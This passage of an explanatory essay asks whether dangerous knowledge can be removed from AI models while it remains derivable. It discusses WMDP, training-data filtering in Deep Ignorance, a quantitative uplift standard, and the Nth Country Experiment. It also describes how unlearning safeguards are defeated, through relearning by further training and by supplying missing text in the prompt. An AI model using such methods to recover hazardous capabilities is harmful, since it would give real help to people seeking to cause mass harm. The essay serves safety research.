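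ROSS's tool never showed a headnote to anyone. Its outputs contained only passages from public documents, so a filter would have had nothing to block. The infringement was the copying during training, which no test of what the tool could recite or deduce would have revealed. If Thomson Reuters wanted the influence of its headnotes removed, ROSS would have to retrain the tool without them, as the counterfactual rule requires.

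The ruling also shows how close protected expression can come to a bare statement of fact. A headnote states a point of law, which nobody owns, and Westlaw's editors generally follow the court's own language. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, still reasoned that a headnote can be creative "by distilling, synthesizing or explaining part of an opinion", as the ABA Journal reports. Similarly, in the novelist's case, a developer might replace her book with other people's plot summaries, which could have their own copyrights even where she can't object to what they reveal.

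Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied *merger*, the doctrine that denies protection to wording when an idea can be stated in very few ways. Without that limit, owning a sentence could amount to owning the fact it states. A short, accurate statement of a legal rule and a statement that a character is someone's daughter are both good candidates for merger.

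The judges stressed that ROSS's tool was not generative, since it only retrieved existing passages. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers still expect other parties to test the ruling's reach almost immediately in pending AI cases. A company that trains a general chatbot on novels has a better argument than ROSS that it isn't competing directly with the works it copied, but that argument would be weaker if people mainly used the chatbot to write sequels.

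## Can dangerous knowledge be removed while it can still be worked out?

A novelist has little to complain about under copyright law if a model deduces her ending from reviews, but deducing a hazardous procedure can itself do harm. The evidence suggests that after a developer deletes such a procedure, a remaining way to work it out matters if it gives someone real help. Even for safety, the evidence does not support the stricter rule that deletion fails unless the model loses every way to work the procedure out. More of the remaining ways will give real help as models get better at reasoning.

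### Data removal and capability control

Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, distinguish data removal from capability control. Data removal has a definite target, such as one patient's records. Capability control aims to make a model unable to do something, and an ability has no such clear boundary. In their account, a fact is typically stored in a fairly small part of a model, while an ability combines many pieces of knowledge, sometimes from different fields, each of which may be harmless on its own.

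Barez and colleagues consider privacy requests the most promising use of unlearning, and hazard removal a much less promising one. After a developer removes a chemical synthesis, the model may reconstruct it from the harmless chemistry it retains, or find another way to the same result. A model might similarly assemble an attack on a computer system from basic programming concepts. Barez and colleagues want tests of unlearning to look for this kind of recombination as well as for the deleted content.

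They argue for this danger but don't test it. The closest experiment, in *Connecting the Dots*, involved single hidden facts rather than a whole procedure.

In the school-chemistry example from Bogen and colleagues, removing the harmless pieces too would make the model useless to chemistry students and to anyone with a question about medicines or cleaning products. It would protect very few people, since anyone can buy the textbook.

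Bogen and colleagues add the example of a model that proposes molecules for new drugs. Such a model is meant to reduce the expertise that drug discovery requires. Its output alone doesn't establish whether a molecule will help or harm a patient, so companies run laboratory tests and trials. A developer couldn't remove everything the model uses to suggest harmful molecules without also removing what it uses to suggest useful ones.

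Broad removal can make a model less safe. Barez and colleagues point out that a model needs some understanding of security flaws to recognize and avoid them. If a developer removes that understanding, the model may write vulnerable code.

### Questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge

Researchers need questions about hazardous knowledge to test whether a model has lost it, but publishing those questions could spread the knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by using questions about nearby topics. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. An early version has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, which cost over $200,000 to develop.

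The questions cover knowledge that is a "precursor, neighbor, or component" of something dangerous. A precursor is an earlier stage of the same work, a neighbor is a topic close to the limit of what experts consider safe to publish, and a component is one part of a larger whole, such as a cyberweapon. Li and colleagues expect a model that loses the precursors to also lose much of what depends on them, which is a rough form of deep unlearning.

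The researchers checked whether the benchmark's public questions could stand in for more sensitive ones by using 122 biology questions they had set aside as too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on these private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. The unlearning method, which the same researchers developed, reduced the larger model's accuracy on the public biology questions from 76.3% to 30.9%, where guessing would give 25%. The model's score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 72.9% to 69.0%.

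The method did more damage to knowledge close to its target. On the smaller model, it also removed introductory virology and computer security, which students and defenders need. Li and colleagues ran into the school-chemistry problem in practice, and didn't try to unlearn chemistry at all because they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities.

WMDP is less informative about what a model can work out. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it knows into the right sequence of steps. They are more confident about low scores, which they take as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack. But they counted the answer letter that the model immediately gave the highest probability as its answer, so it had no chance to reason. A model that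 fails in this format might still reach the answer after several pages of working. The private questions had the same format, so they don't test for this either.

Multiple-choice scores can also overstate what a model knows. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right. For their own tests, they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone.

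### Training a model without the dangerous texts

A model can often relearn knowledge that a developer removed after training. O'Brien and colleagues therefore tried to keep dangerous knowledge out from the start. They filtered material related to biological threats out of the training text, then trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of the filtered text. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters.

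Another language model first extracted a list of keywords from 24,453 biology papers that accompany WMDP. The filter flagged any training document that contained at least two of these keywords. In one version, a small classifier then reviewed the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored those it classified as harmless. The stricter version dropped every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the documents from the main stage and 9.36% from the last. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

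These filtered models come close to the retrained model in the counterfactual rule, because they learned ordinary science without the hazardous texts. When they judged each possible answer without seeing the others, they did no better than chance on the biology questions. On multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than an unfiltered model but higher than models treated with *circuit breaking*, which is applied after training and scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss in unrelated abilities.

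Filtering also withstood over ten times as much further training on related biology texts as the best earlier safeguards did. O'Brien and colleagues caution that even this amount of training is modest in absolute terms, though they suspect an attacker would struggle to collect good material.

The researchers then tested what happens when someone supplies the missing information. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and compared how models did with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. Both filtered and unfiltered models did well with the abstract. Circuit breaking made it harder for models to use the abstract, but no defense withstood an attack that combined supplied text with further training.

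The filtered models only had to find a fact in the abstract and repeat it. Each abstract contained the answer, and Claude was instructed to write questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the abstract at hand. This result is therefore not evidence that models can derive what a developer has filtered out. Testing that would require giving a model only ordinary textbooks and asking for a conclusion that appears in none of them.

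O'Brien and colleagues also trained some models on deliberately false documents about biological threats, hoping to reduce the models' knowledge further. The false documents often raised their test scores instead. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology writing, even when it is wrong, makes a model better at guessing. If so, a higher score on such tests doesn't necessarily mean that a model knows more.

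The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small, and the researchers stopped training them once an unfiltered version got half the WMDP biology questions right. Current models are far more capable and can reason at length before answering. The filtered models' chance-level scores therefore show that filtering can remove recall, but a stronger model with the same gaps might still work out the missing knowledge.

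Later work has mostly tried to make filtering more precise. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that *Deep Ignorance*'s classifier could catch 98% of hazardous documents, but that only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The paper studies *knowledge localization*, in which a developer trains a model so that hazardous material mostly affects a reserved group of parameters, then deletes those parameters. Hazardous documents the developer failed to label tend to affect the same parameters. In one experiment the paper cites, this kind of method worked even when the developer had identified only half of the harmful examples.

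*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens rather than whole documents, because unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents and dropping those would waste good text. The paper also mentions two earlier studies that found a side effect of filtering, which is that a model trained on less text about a dangerous subject can be harder to teach to refuse questions about it correctly.

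Better filters and localization help a developer who has missed some hazardous texts or dropped too many harmless ones. But hazardous knowledge can still be worked out from the ordinary science that these methods are designed to keep.

### Three physicists and a library

In the Nth Country Experiment, the Livermore weapons laboratory in the United States tested whether people could design a nuclear weapon from permitted sources (National Security Archive, 2025). The name refers to the worry that another, unknown country would be next to build one. In the spring of 1964 the laboratory asked two physicists with recent doctorates to produce a "credible" design. A third joined in 1965, and one of the original two left in 1966.

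They could use only public literature and had to avoid all contact with classified information, though the laboratory gave them unclassified help with computing. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give them a hint through a facial expression.

The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it lasted about three, with the physicists working part-time. One of them recalled a veteran weapons designer telling them afterwards that their device "would have made a pretty impressive bang".

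But nobody built the design, and the government has blacked out most of the report, including its main conclusions. The Nuclear Museum considers it undetermined whether the design would have worked. The physicists were also far from typical, ranking in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. The weapons designer suggested that not just any three physicists could have done the same. The physicists also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, unlike the scientists of the Second World War.

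Turning a design into a weapon also takes practical skills that people learn by doing the work alongside others. According to the National Security Archive, access to the nuclear material is still the greatest barrier. The physicists' report assumed an industrial operation with several hundred staff.

Secrecy had kept the design out of the public literature about as thoroughly as a developer could hope to keep a procedure out of training data. Secrecy probably failed if the only test is whether anyone could still derive the design. But the derivation took exceptional people years of work with a national laboratory's library and computers, so secrecy still protected the design from almost everyone else. A rule that treats every derivable fact as unforgotten would not count this protection.

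### Measuring the help that remains

Under the uplift standard, dangerous knowledge can count as removed even if it can still be worked out. A route from retained knowledge to a hazard matters only if it is short and reliable enough to help someone who could not otherwise succeed. Bogen and colleagues quote two similar tests. A US executive order, since rescinded, was concerned with models "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts", and OpenAI's safety framework asked whether a model gives "meaningfully improved assistance" to someone with basic training in the field.

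We can write uplift as a difference between two probabilities:

uplift = Pr[success with the model] − Pr[success without it].

Suppose a developer has filtered every description of a procedure out of the training data, so a model has to work out its five steps from general knowledge. The table gives invented chances that each of three models gets a step right. All three have the same knowledge, but Model B is half as likely as Model A to get each step wrong, and Model C is half as likely as Model B.

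| Step | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.950 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.925 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.900 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.925 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.850 |
| All five steps | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.62 |

If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the route is the product of the chances of completing each of the five steps. It rises from 9% with Model A to 62% with Model C, almost seven times as high, though no single step becomes much more than twice as likely to succeed. If a person without a model has a 2% chance, the uplift grows from 7 percentage points with Model A to 34 with Model B and 60 with Model C, even though no new knowledge is added.

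Filtering also achieves less as models improve. Suppose each of the three models would succeed 90% of the time if it had memorized the procedure. Filtering out the same texts then lowers Model A's chance of success by 81 percentage points but Model C's by only 28.

Repeated attempts help here too if the user can tell when a step has gone wrong. Three independent attempts per step raise Model A's chance from 9% to 69%, though the gain would usually be smaller in practice because real models tend to repeat their mistakes. A user may be able to check a step in seconds in computer security, but a failed attempt in a laboratory can take weeks, use up scarce materials or injure the person making it.

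The difficulty of practical work can keep uplift low even if a model's reasoning is excellent. Suppose a beginner with perfect instructions has a 5% chance of carrying out the procedure correctly. With Model C's instructions, the chance would then be about 3%. This limit holds only while the model can't also help with the practical work, for instance by diagnosing what went wrong from a photograph.

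A developer also doesn't always have to remove much. Suppose the fifth step depends on a few specialized facts. If removing them lowers Model C's chance at that step from 85% to 5%, then by the same calculation its chance of completing the whole route falls from 62% to 4%. Choosing which step to target resembles finding a minimum cut in a graph, except that the developer would choose the step whose loss does least harm to other users. This generally favors removing specialized knowledge and leaving the chemistry curriculum alone.

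Blocking one step is enough only if the user can't go around it. If a second, independent route works 40% of the time, the chance that at least one route works is 42%. The developer must therefore look for alternative routes, as Barez and colleagues recommend, but can ignore those that are too long or unreliable to help anyone.

### Objections to uplift

Defenders of full closure can reply that even a low uplift can be dangerous. If a thousand people attempt something terrible, an uplift of one percentage point means ten more successes, and even one is too many if the hazard could kill millions. This is a good reason to set a very low threshold for the worst hazards. It doesn't justify removing knowledge that adds nothing to what a person could learn from a schoolbook, because removing it would prevent none of those ten successes.

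Uplift is also hard to measure. Researchers can't ask volunteers to carry out the real procedure, so they use harmless substitutes or expert judgment. A mistake in either could leave a dangerous route open. The strict rule also carries this risk, because the developer can't close a route that testers have overlooked.

The formula's most serious weakness is in its second term, a person's chance of success "without the model". If that person may use every other model on the market, each company can truthfully report that its product adds almost nothing to that chance, even if the products together have made it much easier to cause harm. A regulator could prevent this by measuring every company's model against the same baseline, such as a person with textbooks and a search engine but no language model.

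How much a model adds beyond a search engine also depends on the user. O'Brien and colleagues note that a model that finds dangerous information with a search tool probably offers limited uplift, because a person could use the same tool. This reasoning applies to people who can understand the results. In Bogen and colleagues' example, the user who already has a recipe might gain little from a search but a great deal from a model that explains the difficult parts. A test with trained chemists could miss this uplift entirely.

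Controlled access can reduce what legitimate users lose when developers remove more knowledge. Li and colleagues suggest that a developer could offer an unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users such as virologists and security professionals. O'Brien and colleagues propose giving trusted users a filtered model connected to a database of the missing material. Either arrangement could work for specialized knowledge that few people need, but not for school chemistry, because a developer can't vet every student.

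### An answer that nobody had written down

Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) provides recent evidence of a model reconstructing missing information. It concerns a widely used cryptographic standard for digital signatures, which the United States adopted in 2000. The standard contains several "seeds", long numbers that help determine its curves. The National Security Agency supplied them without explaining where they came from. According to the best-known story, an employee made them by putting a joke about himself and a colleague through a scrambling function, then forgot the wording.

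*Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude, the company's model, without mentioning the joke. In under half an hour, Claude found that the seeds had come from an ordinary random-number generator that someone had started with the time on a computer's clock.

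The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda had offered a reward for the answer three years earlier. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, describes writing a separate program that confirmed the result. The method produces about twice as many valid seeds as the standard contains, and nobody knows why the agency skipped the rest.

People had searched for the origin of the seeds for years, so presumably no document in the training data stated it, and some documents repeated the wrong story. Claude's position therefore resembled that of a model trained after every text stating the answer had been deleted, yet it still worked out the answer from published numbers and general knowledge of how programmers worked in the 1990s. The answer was harmless, but a developer who wanted to keep it from the model could not have done so by deleting texts that stated it.

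The problem was also unusually well suited to a model because the solution took few steps and a computer could check each guess against the published seeds, which made wrong guesses easy to discard. Some computer security problems are also short and easy to check. A biological procedure has more steps, and a model can't check most of them without a laboratory. The case is therefore strong evidence that models can recover some missing facts, but weak evidence that they can recover a long practical procedure.

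### Passing a test once

Uplift depends on reasoning as well as knowledge, so filtering a dataset doesn't ensure that every model trained on it will stay within a limit on uplift. Suppose a regulator allows an uplift of up to 10 percentage points. Model A passes with 7, but Model B, trained by the same developer on the same filtered data a year later, fails with 34. The developer has to test every new model, and perhaps retest existing ones when they get more time to reason or better tools.

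As models get better at reasoning, they can use weaker clues and longer chains of inference. Under the strict rule, the developer would therefore have to keep removing facts that were once too remote from the hazard to matter, eventually including facts taught in school.

If a model fails a test, a company can restrict access to it on its own servers, but it can't recall a model it has published. Even though the published model's knowledge stays the same, someone could later use a stronger model to question it and work out what was removed. Before publishing, the developer should test what the best available reasoner can work out from the model's knowledge, and leave a margin for better ones.

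Filtering is still worth doing because it removes the easiest route to dangerous knowledge and may leave only routes that most people can't follow. But if models become good enough to complete those routes from ordinary science, a developer can't solve the problem by removing more knowledge without ruining the model for everyone else. Protection then has to come from controls on who can use the model and what it will answer, and from checks outside the model. For example, Li and colleagues recommend that suppliers screen every order for synthetic DNA, which would stop some attackers however they had learned what to order.
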